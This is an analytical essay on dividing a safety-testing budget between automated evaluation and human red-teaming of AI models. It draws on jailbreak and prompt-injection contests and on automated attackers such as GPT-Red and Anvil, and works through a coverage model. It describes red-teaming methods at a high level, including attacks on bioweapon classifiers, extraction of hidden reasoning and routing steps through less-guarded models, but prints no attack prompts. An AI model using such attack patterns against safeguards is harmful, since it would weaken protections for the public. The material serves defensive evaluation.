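An hour is also a poor unit for comparing the two. Chen and colleagues gave 28 experienced human researchers up to eight hours each to propose a method, at a cost of up to $1,200 per person. For each type of failure, five AI researchers worked in parallel for up to 48 hours at $4 an hour each, or up to $960 in total before GPU time. An attempt therefore cost about the same on both sides, even though the AI researchers were 38 times cheaper per hour. Chen and colleagues do not treat the results as a direct comparison, because the humans could not test and revise their ideas, while the AI researchers' best result came from about 150 scored methods. The work was also about fixing known failures, where a benchmark quickly shows whether a method has worked. The hourly rates are useful as prices, but they do not measure how much assurance an hour of testing provides.

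### What a red-teaming day costs

A day of human red-teaming also has four main costs: pay, recruitment, access and security, and judging the results. The $1,000 day in the earlier example might consist of $600 in pay, $100 for recruitment, $150 for access and security, and $150 for a specialist to spend an hour judging the findings. If the tester earned $150 an hour instead of $75, the day would cost $1,600.

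Recruitment includes finding people with the right skills, vetting them and teaching them how the system works. Most of this happens once per person, so its cost per day falls as the engagement gets longer. A tester who costs $1,500 to recruit and train adds $750 a day to a two-day exercise but only $100 a day to a three-week one.

Three weeks is a realistic length for difficult red-teaming. METR reports that one of its employees spent that long attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents, and that a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee later did the same at OpenAI. At $150 an hour, labor for the OpenAI exercise would cost $36,000, less than a tenth of the cost of model usage in the six-day Hugging Face investigation.

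Giving outside testers access is expensive because they may see confidential systems or use a model before its safeguards are finished. They need separate accounts and secure equipment, and someone has to watch for leaks. Attackers also target evaluators. METR says that in 2026 attackers stole one of the keys it uses to access public models and later probed its publicly accessible infrastructure, though it believes they reached no sensitive information. Some security spending stays the same however many testers there are, so p_H includes only the part that grows with each extra day of testing.

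### Why prizes understate human effort

Prize contests appear to make human testing very cheap. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a demo version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had new filters for questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Entrants had to get the model to answer a forbidden question at each of eight levels. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 people took part over about a week and had more than 300,000 chat interactions. Anthropic paid $55,000 in prizes, which is $162 per participant or 18 cents per interaction.

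Four teams shared all the prize money, and the other entrants earned nothing. If each interaction took one minute of a person's time, the contest used 5,000 hours of work, and the prizes came to $11 an hour. At $150 an hour, the same work would have cost $750,000. One minute is a guess, and entrants who used software to send prompts would have needed less time. But even at ten seconds per interaction, the work would have cost $125,000 at the same hourly rate, more than twice the prize money.

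If people entered contests only for money and judged their chances correctly, they would stop entering once the expected prize no longer covered their time, and the prizes would roughly match the value of the work. Work worth much more than the prizes suggests that people also enter for fun or reputation, or that they overestimate their chances.

For a single contest, a developer's isocost line should contain only what the developer pays, and free labor is a bargain. But the contest price is unreliable for planning more testing. Volunteers may not return for a fifth contest, and a developer that needs 100 more days of skilled work in a particular field will probably have to pay for them. Dividing the contest's findings by its prize money also overstates how much paid testers would find for the same money, because most of the hours behind those findings were unpaid.

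The prize money also leaves out the cost of running the contest and judging entries. Prize money is hard to predict, too. Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first entrant to pass every level with different jailbreaks and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal one, $30,000 in all. It paid nearly twice that because two teams passed with different jailbreaks, a third with a universal jailbreak, and a fourth with a borderline case.

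Prizes also cost least when the model resists attacks best. If nobody had passed all eight levels, Anthropic might have paid nothing for 300,000 failed attacks, and those failures would have been much better evidence of safety than the actual result. A tester should therefore estimate a contest's price per day of skilled effort before it starts, by adding the expected prizes to the running costs and dividing by the expected number of days.

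### Curved isocost lines

When prices change with the amount bought, the isocost line is curved. Its steepness at any point is c_A / c_H, where c_A is the cost of the next unit of automated evaluation and c_H is the cost of the next unit of human red-teaming.

A shortage of specialists raises c_H. In *The situation we are in*, Haggstrom quotes a statement that METR, other independent evaluators and safety teams at AI companies are "woefully under-resourced" and struggling to carry out all the assessments that companies and governments request. When organizations compete for the same few specialists, an evaluator has to outbid the others or accept less experienced testers.

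Suppose the budget is $20,000, automated batches cost $200 each, and red-teaming costs $1,000 a day for the first ten days and $2,000 a day after that. The tester can buy 100 batches, 15 days of red-teaming, or 50 batches and ten days. A straight line between the first two options would allow only 7.5 days with 50 batches, so the isocost line bows away from the origin. This shape favors mixtures, because the tester can hire only the cheaper specialists and spend the rest of the budget on automated batches.

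Hiring another specialist can cost more than that person's pay. If ten people work for $1,000 a day and the eleventh asks for $1,200, an employer who must pay everyone equally has to give the other ten a raise. The eleventh person then adds $3,200 a day to the bill.

At short notice, extra people may not be available at any price. The isocost line then stops at the maximum number of human days available, and all further spending has to go to software. The Hugging Face investigation was close to this situation, since the small team had only six days on site.

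Discounts on model usage bend the isocost line the other way. If red-teaming still costs $1,000 a day but batches cost $200 each for the first 50 and $100 each after that, the same $20,000 buys 20 red-teaming days, 150 batches, or 50 batches and ten days. A straight line between the extremes would allow about 13 days alongside 50 batches, so this isocost line bows toward the origin and mixtures become less attractive. Even with convex isoquants, a point of tangency is then the best split nearby only if the isoquant curves more sharply than the isocost line; otherwise it may be the worst.

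The two prices can also depend on each other. In a field such as virology, the same experts may be able to check flagged answers and attack the model. Hiring more of them for red-teaming then raises the price of automated testing too, so the tester has to work out the total cost of each mix instead of pricing the two methods separately.

### Cheaper AI and more expensive evaluations

The price of a given level of AI performance is falling very quickly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. For example, the cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in under 18 months.

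The rate depends heavily on what one measures. Roodman and Bye found that costs fall 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new but only 4.7-fold two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) collects earlier estimates, including falls of 24.5-fold and 3.23-fold a year on two mathematics benchmarks. Some of the decline may come from AI companies selling at a loss, as one reader commented under Roodman and Bye's article.

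The fall in price applies to AI attackers and graders whenever an older level of ability is good enough, but not to the people who prepare tests and check results. In the invented $200 batch, running the models and grading cost $70. A 13-fold fall would reduce that to about $5, but the whole batch would still cost about $135.

A tester also cannot replace the model under test with a cheaper one. In the talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Cottier (2025) pointed out that reasoning models perform better the more one spends on running them. Testers therefore have to pay for long runs at the newest model's price to find out what it can do, and Cottier thought that thorough and timely evaluation might cost millions of dollars a year. Waiting would be cheaper, but by then many other people could afford the same capability, and the evaluation would come too late to help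 anyone prepare.

Bova (2025), in *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation*, estimated that running an AI agent on a task costs about twice as much when the task would take a person twice as long. In the data Bova used, the length of task that agents could handle doubled roughly every seven months. If the newest model always cost the same to run on a task of a given length, lengthening the test tasks at that rate would make testing about 3.3 times as expensive each year.

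Most of this money goes on the hardest tasks. Suppose an evaluation's tasks would take a human between 1 and 64 hours, with equal numbers in each doubling of length (1 to 2 hours, 2 to 4 hours, and so on). Under Bova's cost rule, the tasks longer than 32 hours account for 51% of the total cost. Dropping them would cut the cost by about half, but they are the most likely to reveal a new capability.

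Bova simulated evaluators who dropped the hardest tasks first when money ran short. Those who tracked a weighted average of success rates often noticed late, or never, that a model had crossed a danger threshold. Those who fitted a curve relating success to task length, the method METR uses, had no such delay even with large budget cuts. Better analysis can therefore replace some spending on capability tests. This works because success falls fairly smoothly as tasks get longer, but a search for unknown jailbreaks has no similar scale of difficulty to extrapolate from.

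Evaluators' budgets have grown as well. In late 2025, METR (2025) wrote that each of its three main lines of work could use about $5 million in the following year. The model usage in the Hugging Face investigation would have consumed 8% of that $5 million in six days. By August 2026, METR had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Despite this growth, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

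## What automated and human testers each find

Prices determine the slope of the isocost line, while the slope of an isoquant depends on what each kind of testing finds. Between April 2025 and November 2026, at least five teams published direct comparisons of software and people attacking the same targets. The automation changed from scripts run by people in the first comparison to an AI system that searched by itself for a day or two in the last.

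### Crucible

Crucible is a free website where people practice attacking AI systems. Each challenge sets a goal, such as extracting protected information from a chatbot, and the site confirms when someone reaches it. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges over 400 days. Users solved 69.5% of the challenges they attacked with any automation and 47.6% of those they attacked only by hand.

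These are percentages of user-challenge pairs. Only 347 pairs, about 5%, involved automation, so the rates imply roughly 240 solutions with automation and 3,000 by hand. Users also chose their own method, and those who can write a script to attack a chatbot probably know more about security, so they might have solved more challenges by hand too.

The way Mulla and colleagues sorted sessions into automated and manual adds to the problem. They first labeled any session with more than 1,000 requests as automated and any with ten or fewer as manual, then used a classifier and two language models for the less obvious ones. A user who typed five prompts and gave up would therefore normally count as a manual failure, so part of automation's apparent advantage may be persistence. The two language models also disagreed a lot, with one identifying 580 automated sessions and the other 881.

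In 187 of the 347 pairs, the user mixed automated sessions with manual ones. These users succeeded 63.1% of the time, against 76.9% for those who used only automation. Many of them may have turned to scripts only after failing a challenge by hand, which would put more of the hard cases in the mixed group. The lower success rate therefore doesn't establish that the manual work did harm.

On certain challenges that needed creative reasoning, people who succeeded by hand were often 5.2 times as fast as those who used automation. The real advantage may have been larger, because timing started at a user's first submission and left out any time spent writing a script beforehand.

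The hardest challenge drew 55,201 attempts, of which about 0.03% succeeded. At that rate, a person typing one attempt a minute would need about 55 hours on average to succeed, while a script making one attempt a second would need less than an hour.

### The Attacker Moves Second

Six months later, people still looked better at the most demanding work. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections. A prompt injection is an instruction that an outsider hides in something the model will read, such as an email or a web page. The study used both automated attacks that adapted to each defense and an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

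Human red-teamers succeeded in every contest scenario. Nasr and colleagues called human red-teamers the most effective source of attacks tailored to a defense. They wrote that experts routinely outperformed existing automated methods, which were slow and expensive to run.

How far people outperformed automated testing depends on which automated attack they are compared with. A fixed set of old attacks succeeded in none of the contest scenarios, but the team's own adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against two of the defenses. Contest participants produced 265 successful attacks on one of those defenses and 178 on the other, but these counts can't be ranked against a success rate. The contest also counted a scenario as broken if any of 500 people broke it, so an evaluator can learn little from the result about what three hired red-teamers would achieve.

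The difference between question sets and AI attackers may matter more for dividing a budget than the difference between software and people. Against the same two defenses, fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time. If an evaluator treats the two kinds of software as a single input, A, the marginal product of A will depend almost entirely on which kind the next dollar buys. It would be safer to give them separate budget lines.

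### ARTEMIS

Penetration testers try to break into a computer network with its owner's permission. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, a December 2025 paper by a Stanford-led team (Lin, Jones and colleagues), reports a test on a university network of about 8,000 machines. The team compared ten professionals, several existing AI agents and ARTEMIS, a system of agents it had built. ARTEMIS came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. It found nine valid vulnerabilities, and 82% of its reports were correct.

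ARTEMIS raised more false alarms than the professionals did and had trouble with software that requires clicking through a graphical interface. It missed a serious flaw that eight of the ten professionals found on a machine they reached through such an interface.

The comparison covered only one network and ten people, so the ranking might change on another network. The flaw ARTEMIS missed is more informative than the ranking. A second run would probably have missed it again for the same reason, but eight of the ten professionals found it. An evaluator who had already run ARTEMIS could therefore have gained a lot by hiring someone who ranked below it.

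### GPT-Red

By July 2026, AI attackers had improved a great deal. *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to attack other models by rewarding successful attacks, while those models learned to resist. OpenAI compared it with human red-teamers by recreating an earlier prompt-injection contest internally, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the humans in 13%.

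OpenAI's announcement does not give the number of scenarios, or the time and money each side used, so we cannot convert the percentages into a yield per dollar. It also does not report how many scenarios only the people broke. The two together could have broken anywhere from 84% of the scenarios, if the people succeeded only where GPT-Red did and so added nothing, to 97%, if they succeeded only where it failed.

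Training GPT-Red took as much computing as some of OpenAI's largest post-training runs, which follow a model's initial training on text. The price of one more batch does not include this one-off cost. Outside evaluators can't buy the same batch because OpenAI does not share GPT-Red.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 Sol, which went on to fail on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. That is an excellent result for fixing failures, but it is weaker evidence that few failures remain, because the model had been trained against this attacker. At that rate, another thousand GPT-Red attacks of the same kind would find about half a success on average. A less skilled attacker whose methods weren't used in the training might well find more.

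### Anvil

In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method of finding jailbreaks that would at least match the combined results of the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reported in October that the company had succeeded. The test paired each of eight forbidden questions about biological weapons with each of three generations of the classifiers that block such questions, for a total of 24 pairs. An automated system beat the best human submission in 23 pairs and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, compared with weeks to months for the bounties, which ran between April and September.

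The system, called Anvil, runs many independent Claude sessions at once. Anthropic published a longer account in November. 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese news report on that account, gives results from three areas.

| Area | People | Anvil |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | In one bounty, 430 hours over more than seven weeks produced a severe jailbreak for one of eight questions and weaker ones for three | Better than the best submission in 23 of 24 pairs and level in one |
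| Cyberattacks | Experts reported success in 11 of the 22 combinations of task and model they tried | Success in all 24 combinations, the first in each within 0.5 to 3.5 hours |
| Revealing a model's hidden reasoning | First substantial leak after about 102,200 requests | First substantial leak after 435 requests |

Anthropic chose the goal, built the system and judged the result, so an outside replication would be useful. The 24 biology pairs are also not fully independent, because an attack that works on one generation of a classifier may work on the next. Still, beating the best of hundreds of people is much harder than beating the average one, and lenient judging alone would not easily explain 23 wins with no losses.

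Anvil's 24 to 48 hours are not comparable to the bounty's 430 hours, because Anvil's figure is elapsed time, with many sessions running in parallel, while the bounty's is hours of human work. A developer facing a release deadline cares about elapsed time, but to divide a budget, the developer needs to know what Anvil's sessions cost.

Some of Anvil's advantage may come from access to the classifier's scores. 智东西 reports that Anvil has tools for probing them, which Anthropic's previous automated system lacked. If the bounty participants saw only whether a classifier had blocked them, they had less information than Anvil. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* recommends deeper access because it lets red-teamers find more sophisticated vulnerabilities. The government testers in that collaboration received early versions of safeguards and several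 configurations of the model, including unprotected ones. Bounty results therefore probably understate what well-informed experts can do.

The experts' success rate in cyberattacks depends heavily on whether attacks that used a second model count. In nine of their 11 successes, the experts had used a second model with weaker safeguards, or none, to write or run some of the code. Anthropic excluded these because it required the protected model to carry out every step itself, which left two successes in 22 combinations, or 9% instead of 50%. This rule makes sense for measuring how well one model's safeguards work, but real attackers would have no reason to follow it, so a tester estimating the danger they pose would want to know about all 11.

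In the tests of hidden reasoning, the human experts must have used a lot of software. They sent about 2.04 million requests in the whole exercise, too many to type by hand, while Anvil sent 132,000. The experts took more than 27 hours to find their first substantial leak, and if the 102,200 requests belong to those hours, they were sending about one a second. The tests therefore compared experts directing scripts with an AI agent directing itself. The worst leaks that each side found were about equally severe.

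An outside evaluator with a copy of Anvil could not easily get the same results, because the attacking model's own safeguards would block most of the work. When Anthropic left those safeguards on, they stopped 97% of red-teaming sessions, 85% of them at the first request. An evaluator limited to the public version of a model would therefore get far less from each dollar of automated attack than Anthropic does, and should presumably buy more human testing.

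Estimates of automated yield also go out of date quickly. With similar attack budgets, Anvil succeeded at 118 of 124 cybersecurity tasks and the company's previous automated system at 75. Anvil usually improves when Anthropic gives it a stronger Claude model. A developer that based its 2027 budget on the October 2025 contest would buy too little automation, at least for this kind of search.

### Strategies that only one side found

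The most useful Anvil data for dividing a budget show how much its strategies overlap with those of human testers. In the biology tests, Anthropic's researchers sampled transcripts from the bounty participants and from Anvil. Claude described the strategies in each and sorted them into 54 groups. The participants and Anvil both used strategies from 30 of the groups, only the participants used 18, and only Anvil used six.

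People therefore covered 48 strategy groups and Anvil 36, with 30 in common. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI*, written in the GPT-4 period, observed that automated attackers often repeated known strategies or produced new ones that did not work. Anvil's narrower coverage fits the first problem, but it does not have the second, since the six groups that only it used had a median score of 0.65, compared with 0.38 for the 18 that only people used. Anvil also had the higher average score in 21 of the 30 shared groups.

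These figures give some support for keeping human testers, since a test that used only Anvil would have missed a third of the known strategies. But many more people worked on the human side, over months, so the extra variety may simply reflect more effort. The strategies that only people used also mostly scored lower, and some may not have been worth trying. A median of 0.38 still leaves room for a few strong strategies among the 18, and those would be the ones worth paying for.

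The number of groups is also partly arbitrary. If Claude had sorted the same transcripts into ten broad groups, both sides would probably have used nearly all of them, whereas most of 500 narrow groups would have belonged to one side only. A strategy labeled human-only may also appear in an Anvil transcript that nobody sampled. And researchers can give Anvil strategies to start from, so some of the 30 shared groups may have come from people.

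### Estimating what both sides missed

Overlap can also give an estimate of how many strategies neither side found. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back and see how many turn up in a second catch. If half the marked fish turn up again, the second catch probably contained about half of all the fish.

Here people made the first catch, of 48 strategy groups. Anvil found 30 of those, or 62.5%. If Anvil found 62.5% of all groups, including the unknown ones, then its 36 groups imply a total of 36 / 0.625. The general formula is

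N = (n_1 × n_2) / m = (48 × 36) / 30 = 57.6,

where n_1 and n_2 are the numbers that each side found, m is the number that both found and N is the estimated total. The two sides found 54 groups between them, so about four remain unseen. Even if the method's assumptions held perfectly, chance could move the estimate of the total by about five groups in either direction.

The important assumption is that Anvil was as likely to find a strategy that people had missed as one they had found. This fails when both tend to miss the same strategies. Suppose there were 40 more groups that neither could ever find. The counts would still be 48, 36 and 30, and the formula would still give 57.6.

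The bias is large even when every group can be found. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 100 groups, 60 easy and 40 hard. Each side searches independently, with an 80% chance of finding each easy group and a 10% chance of finding each hard one. On average, each side finds 52 groups, and about 39 of those are found by both. The formula then estimates a total of about 70 groups, with about five unseen, when about 35 are actually unseen.

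The human and automated testers in the Anvil comparison probably share blind spots. Both attacked the same classifiers with the same eight questions. Claude learned from text that people wrote, which presumably included discussions of jailbreaks, and researchers could also suggest strategies to Anvil. FAR.AI's experiment also suggests shared blind spots, since its software and its red-teamer mostly succeeded in the same places.

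Some errors push the estimate up instead. If human testers deliberately look where automated tests miss problems, the overlap shrinks and the formula gives a larger total. Transcripts missing from the sample have the same effect. A developer making a safety claim can't rely on either error to cancel the effect of shared blind spots, and should treat four as close to a minimum.

A developer could partly check the assumption by splitting the human testers into separate teams that don't share notes. With three or more lists of failures, statisticians can estimate how strongly the lists depend on each other. They still can't detect failures that no team can find.

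### Average yield and the yield of the next dollar

These comparisons report averages, totals or best results. But applying the tangency condition requires knowing how much assurance the next dollar would add if spent on automated or human testing, given the testing already done.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the first $10,000 of automated testing finds 20 serious failures, the second finds six more and the third finds one more. A $10,000 red-teaming exercise finds eight, five of which the first $20,000 of automated testing also finds. A developer who has already spent $20,000 on automated testing would therefore find three new failures by spending the next $10,000 on red-teaming, but only one by spending it on more automated testing. This is true even though automated testing finds more failures than red-teaming both in its first $10,000 (20 against eight) and on average over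 $30,000 (nine per $10,000 against eight).

The hidden-reasoning tests show how quickly a yield can fall. Anvil's first substantial leak took 435 requests, which is the source of the headline ratio of 1 to 235. After 102,200 requests, it had succeeded on at least 38 of 76 tasks. The other 37 successes therefore took up to 2,750 requests each on average, about six times as many as the first, and the last few may have taken even more. A developer who budgeted for 435 requests per success would greatly overestimate how many successes the next hundred thousand requests would produce.

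Better safeguards also reduce the yield. 智东西 reports how many requests Anvil needed before half of its sessions produced a substantial leak. For Claude Opus 5.5, the number rose from 2,631 with an early version of the classifier to 9,003 with the current one, and for Claude Fable 5.1 it rose from 1,254 to 3,764. At a constant price per request, each find became about three times as expensive. Whether the budget should then move toward human testers depends on whether their finds rose in price by a smaller factor, which these figures do not cover.

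A fixed set of tests can stop finding new failures while real ones remain. Over several rounds of improvement, the share of saved attacks that got past Anthropic's classifier fell from 31.5% to 0.4%. In real traffic to Claude Opus 5, the success rate of attempts to extract hidden reasoning fell only from 18.6% to 8.1%. Replaying the saved attacks again would have found almost nothing new, even though some real users were still succeeding. On Claude Fable 5.1, the rate in real traffic fell from 33.8% to zero, so the two measures don't always diverge. Anthropic made other improvements in the same period, so the classifier accounts for only part of the progress.

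The value of the next dollar also depends on how the developer measures assurance. If the developer cares only about the worst jailbreak for each question and classifier, the bounty was worth nothing once Anvil had run, because Anvil matched or beat the best human submission in all 24 pairs in the biology comparison. If the developer cares instead about how many kinds of attack it knows, the bounty was useful because it added 18 groups to Anvil's 36. Running Anvil after the bounty would have added only six groups to the bounty's 48.

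Coverage, which weights new finds by severity, falls between these two extremes. It can be estimated very crudely by multiplying the number of groups that only one side found by their median score, which gives 18 × 0.38 = 6.8 for people and 6 × 0.65 = 3.9 for Anvil. By this estimate, people added more than Anvil did, even though Anvil won nearly every comparison of best results. The estimate ignores that Anvil also made many shared strategies more effective, and accounting for each side's cost in dollars could reverse the result.

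A developer can estimate the yield of the next dollar from its own records, using a method developed by I. J. Good and Alan Turing. If testers have recorded n sessions, and f strategies appear in exactly one session each, the chance that the next session shows a new strategy is roughly f / n. Many strategies seen only once suggest that many more remain undiscovered. To estimate what human testers would add to software, the developer can count only the strategies that appear in exactly one human session and nowhere in the software's records. Swapping the two gives the estimate for what software would add to human testers.

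For example, suppose human testers have recorded 200 sessions, and five strategies each appear in only one session and nowhere in the software's records. The next human session has about a 2.5% chance of revealing a strategy that neither people nor software have found. If a day of 20 sessions costs $1,000, people find about 0.5 new strategies per $1,000. Suppose the software has made 5,000 runs, and four strategies each appear in only one run and nowhere in the human records. Each further run has a 0.08% chance of revealing a new strategy. If 100 runs cost $200, the software finds 0.4 new strategies per $1,000. People find slightly more for the same money, so the developer should move a little of the budget toward them and count again. This rule assumes that future sessions will resemble past ones, and a tester would still have to weight the new strategies by severity.

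Failures that neither method can find distort capture-recapture estimates but not this calculation of the split, because they add nothing to the yield of either input. They still affect how safe the model is, and a developer could divide its budget optimally and miss them all.

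## Drawing the isoquants and solving for the split

A developer can count recent finds to decide where to move the next few dollars, but to split a whole budget in advance, they need a formula for how coverage grows with spending on each input.

### The coverage model

From here on, A and H are the amounts spent on automated evaluation and human red-teaming, in thousands of dollars. The isocost line is then A + H = B, with a slope of −1, and the tangency condition becomes MP_A = MP_H. If either kind of testing gets cheaper, the change appears as more failures found per $1,000.

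Suppose $1,000 of automated testing finds failures in class i at a rate a_i, and $1,000 of red-teaming finds them at a rate h_i. The probability that testing misses a failure in that class is

m_i = exp(−(a_i × A + h_i × H)),

and coverage is C = 1 − (w_1 × m_1 + w_2 × m_2 + …), where w_i is the class's share of total severity. At a rate of 0.02, $1,000 has about a 98% chance of missing a given failure. Each further $1,000 multiplies that chance by 0.98 again, so $50,000 misses the failure about 37% of the time.

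Search theorists have used this form since the 1940s. *A Survey of Allocation Models in Search Theory* (Engler, 1970) describes B. O. Koopman's work for the US Navy on dividing a search for something like a submarine between two areas of sea. Koopman assumed that the searcher moves at random and sometimes crosses water already searched, which produces the same exponential. De Guenin (*Optimum Distribution of Effort*, 1961) considered this assumption fairly realistic for many military searches but a poor fit for some other uses.

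In AI testing, the exponential fits only if all failures in a class are about equally easy to find. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows that when a model attempts one problem repeatedly, its chance of failing every time falls exponentially with the number of attempts. Averaged over problems of varied difficulty, that chance can fall much more slowly, as a power law, because the hardest problems remain unsolved. A developer who puts easy and hard failures in one class will therefore expect too much from repeated testing and should separate them.

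### Why isoquants bend

With a single class, the isoquants are straight lines, as in the earlier example, and the whole budget should go to the input with the higher rate.

The isoquants bend only when the ratio a_i / h_i differs between classes, meaning that each method is relatively better at finding some classes of failure. Adding classes with the same ratio leaves the isoquants straight. For example, if software finds both easy and hard failures at twice the human rate per dollar, a dollar of automation replaces two dollars of red-teaming at any split.

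To see why, take two mixes on the same isoquant and blend them half and half. In each class, the blend's chance of missing a failure is the geometric mean of the two mixes' chances. For example, if one mix misses a failure 10% of the time and the other 40%, the blend misses it √(0.1 × 0.4) = 20% of the time, less than the ordinary average of 25%. A geometric mean never exceeds the ordinary average, so the blend's coverage is at least as high as either mix's. It is strictly higher if the ratios differ, because moving along the isoquant then makes some failures easier to miss and others harder.

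The bend therefore comes from the two methods finding different things.

*Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) proves a closely related result for ordinary software. In its model, each method has its own probability of missing each possible fault. If two applications of one method would be as good as two of the other, then one application of each is better than two of either. With several such methods, the best plan spreads the effort as evenly as possible. The paper also proves that a second application of the same method is usually less useful than it would be if the two applications were independent, because a fault that the first one missed is probably hard for that method, and the second will probably miss it too.

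### A railway-signalling experiment

To illustrate the model, Littlewood and colleagues used data from an earlier experiment on railway-signalling software. The experimenters recruited 88 computer science students and trained half to check code by reading it and half to test it by running it. After exclusions, 27 checkers and 36 testers remained. Each person examined two simulated programs, each with eight planted faults, and the experimenters recorded the share of people who missed each fault. Littlewood and colleagues then calculated what share of the faults a pair of people working independently would miss.

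| Pair | Program 1 | Program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Two checkers | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Two testers | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| One of each | 19.9% | 17.9% |

The mixed pair did best on both programs, even though checkers were better than testers on average. In Program 2, faults that were hard for checkers tended to be easy for testers. In Program 1, faults that were hard for one group were slightly more likely to be hard for the other, but mixing still helped.

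The experiment also shows that miss rates depend on the class of failure. Checkers missed 70.4% of the faults involving labels for the routes trains take through sections of track, while testers missed 29.2%. For all other faults, checkers missed 33.3% and testers 54.6%. A developer who knows these four rates can predict results for a new program by estimating how common each class is, without knowing which individual faults it contains.

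The best combination depends on that estimate. Route-label faults made up a quarter of the planted faults. If they made up half, a pair of testers would miss 19.2% and a mixed pair 19.4%, so using testers alone would be slightly better.

This happens because the choice is limited to whole people, so it isn't an exception to the rule that blends are better. If we apply the coverage model to the same four miss rates and allow fractions of a person's work, the best split puts about a quarter of the effort into checking and misses 18.3%. The two whole-person options lie on either side of that split.

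### Solving the running example

The running example uses invented numbers throughout. A developer has $200,000 and faces two failure classes of equal severity. Familiar failures resemble ones that testers have seen before, and novel failures do not. The rates per $1,000 are:

| Failure class | Automated | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.03 | 0.005 |
| Novel | 0.002 | 0.02 |

Automated testing is six times as productive as red-teaming on familiar failures and a tenth as productive on novel ones. In the Anvil comparison, people and software each used strategies that the other did not. This makes two such classes of failure plausible, but the comparison does not provide the rates.

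The first step is to write the miss probabilities in terms of A alone, using H = 200 − A:

m_1 = exp(−(0.03A + 0.005(200 − A))) = exp(−(1 + 0.025A))

m_2 = exp(−(0.002A + 0.02(200 − A))) = exp(−(4 − 0.018A)).

Next come the marginal products. Another $1,000 of an input finds failures in each class in proportion to its rate, the class's weight and the chance that earlier testing missed them:

MP_A = 0.5 × (0.03 × m_1 + 0.002 × m_2)

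MP_H = 0.5 × (0.005 × m_1 + 0.02 × m_2).

Setting these equal and collecting terms gives 0.025 × m_1 = 0.018 × m_2, or m_1 / m_2 = 0.72. From the first step, m_1 / m_2 is also exp(3 − 0.043A). Taking logarithms,

3 − 0.043A = ln 0.72 = −0.3285, so A = 3.3285 / 0.043 ≈ 77.

The developer should therefore spend about $77,000 on automated testing and $123,000 on red-teaming. Substituting the exact solution into the formulas gives m_1 = 0.053 and m_2 = 0.074, so coverage is 1 − 0.5 × (0.053 + 0.074) = 0.937.

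| Split of $200,000 | Familiar failures found | Novel failures found | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All automated | 99.8% | 33.0% | 0.664 |
| All human | 63.2% | 98.2% | 0.807 |
| $77,000 automated, $123,000 human | 94.7% | 92.6% | 0.937 |

If the whole budget goes to either automated evaluations or human red-teamers, most of it is spent looking for failures that testing has probably already found. At the best split, another $1,000 spent on either input adds about 0.087 percentage points of coverage.

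We draw the isoquant through this point by choosing a level of human spending and solving for the automated spending that keeps coverage at 0.937. All amounts are in thousands of dollars.

| Human | Automated | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 413 | 0 | 413 |
| 200 | 40 | 240 |
| 150 | 58 | 208 |
| 123 | 77 | 200 |
| 100 | 115 | 215 |
| 80 | 235 | 315 |
| 0 | 1,032 | 1,032 |

Reducing human spending from $200,000 to $150,000 requires $18,000 more spending on automation. Reducing it from $100,000 to $80,000 requires $120,000 more, because by then the software is mostly searching for novel failures, which it finds slowly. The isoquant is therefore steep at one end and nearly flat at the other. It touches the $200,000 isocost line only at the best split.

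A developer could match the all-human plan's coverage of 0.807 by spending $49,000 on automation and $70,000 on red-teaming. This mix costs $119,000 instead of $200,000.

### How the split changes with the budget

The best split depends on the size of the budget. The first $1,000 of automated testing adds about 1.6 percentage points of coverage and the first $1,000 of red-teaming about 1.25, so a very small budget should go entirely to automation. At about $12,000, automation has found enough of the familiar failures that its marginal product has fallen to that of red-teaming. Beyond that, about 35 cents of each additional dollar should go to automation and 65 cents to red-teaming to keep the two marginal products equal. Automation's share of the total budget therefore falls to 43% at $100,000 and 39% at $200,000.

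Koopman's search model has similar thresholds. As Engler explains, all the effort should go to the more promising region until searching has lowered the chance of success there to the level in the other region. With many regions, some may get no effort at all. The main difference is that an hour of Koopman's search covers one region, while a dollar of testing can find failures in several classes.

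Koopman also showed that a searcher gains nothing by waiting to see whether the first part of a search fails before planning the rest. The same is true in the coverage model, so a developer who divides $100,000 in the best way, finds nothing and then receives another $100,000 should end up with the same $77,000 and $123,000. This assumes the developer knows the rates. In practice, early results provide information about them, which is a good reason to keep some money back.

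### When automated testing gets cheaper

Suppose automated testing becomes five times as productive per dollar in both classes, so its rates rise to 0.15 and 0.01. The same steps give m_1 / m_2 = 0.01 / 0.145 = 0.069 and A = 5.674 / 0.155 ≈ 37. The developer should cut automated spending by more than half and spend the savings on human red-teamers.

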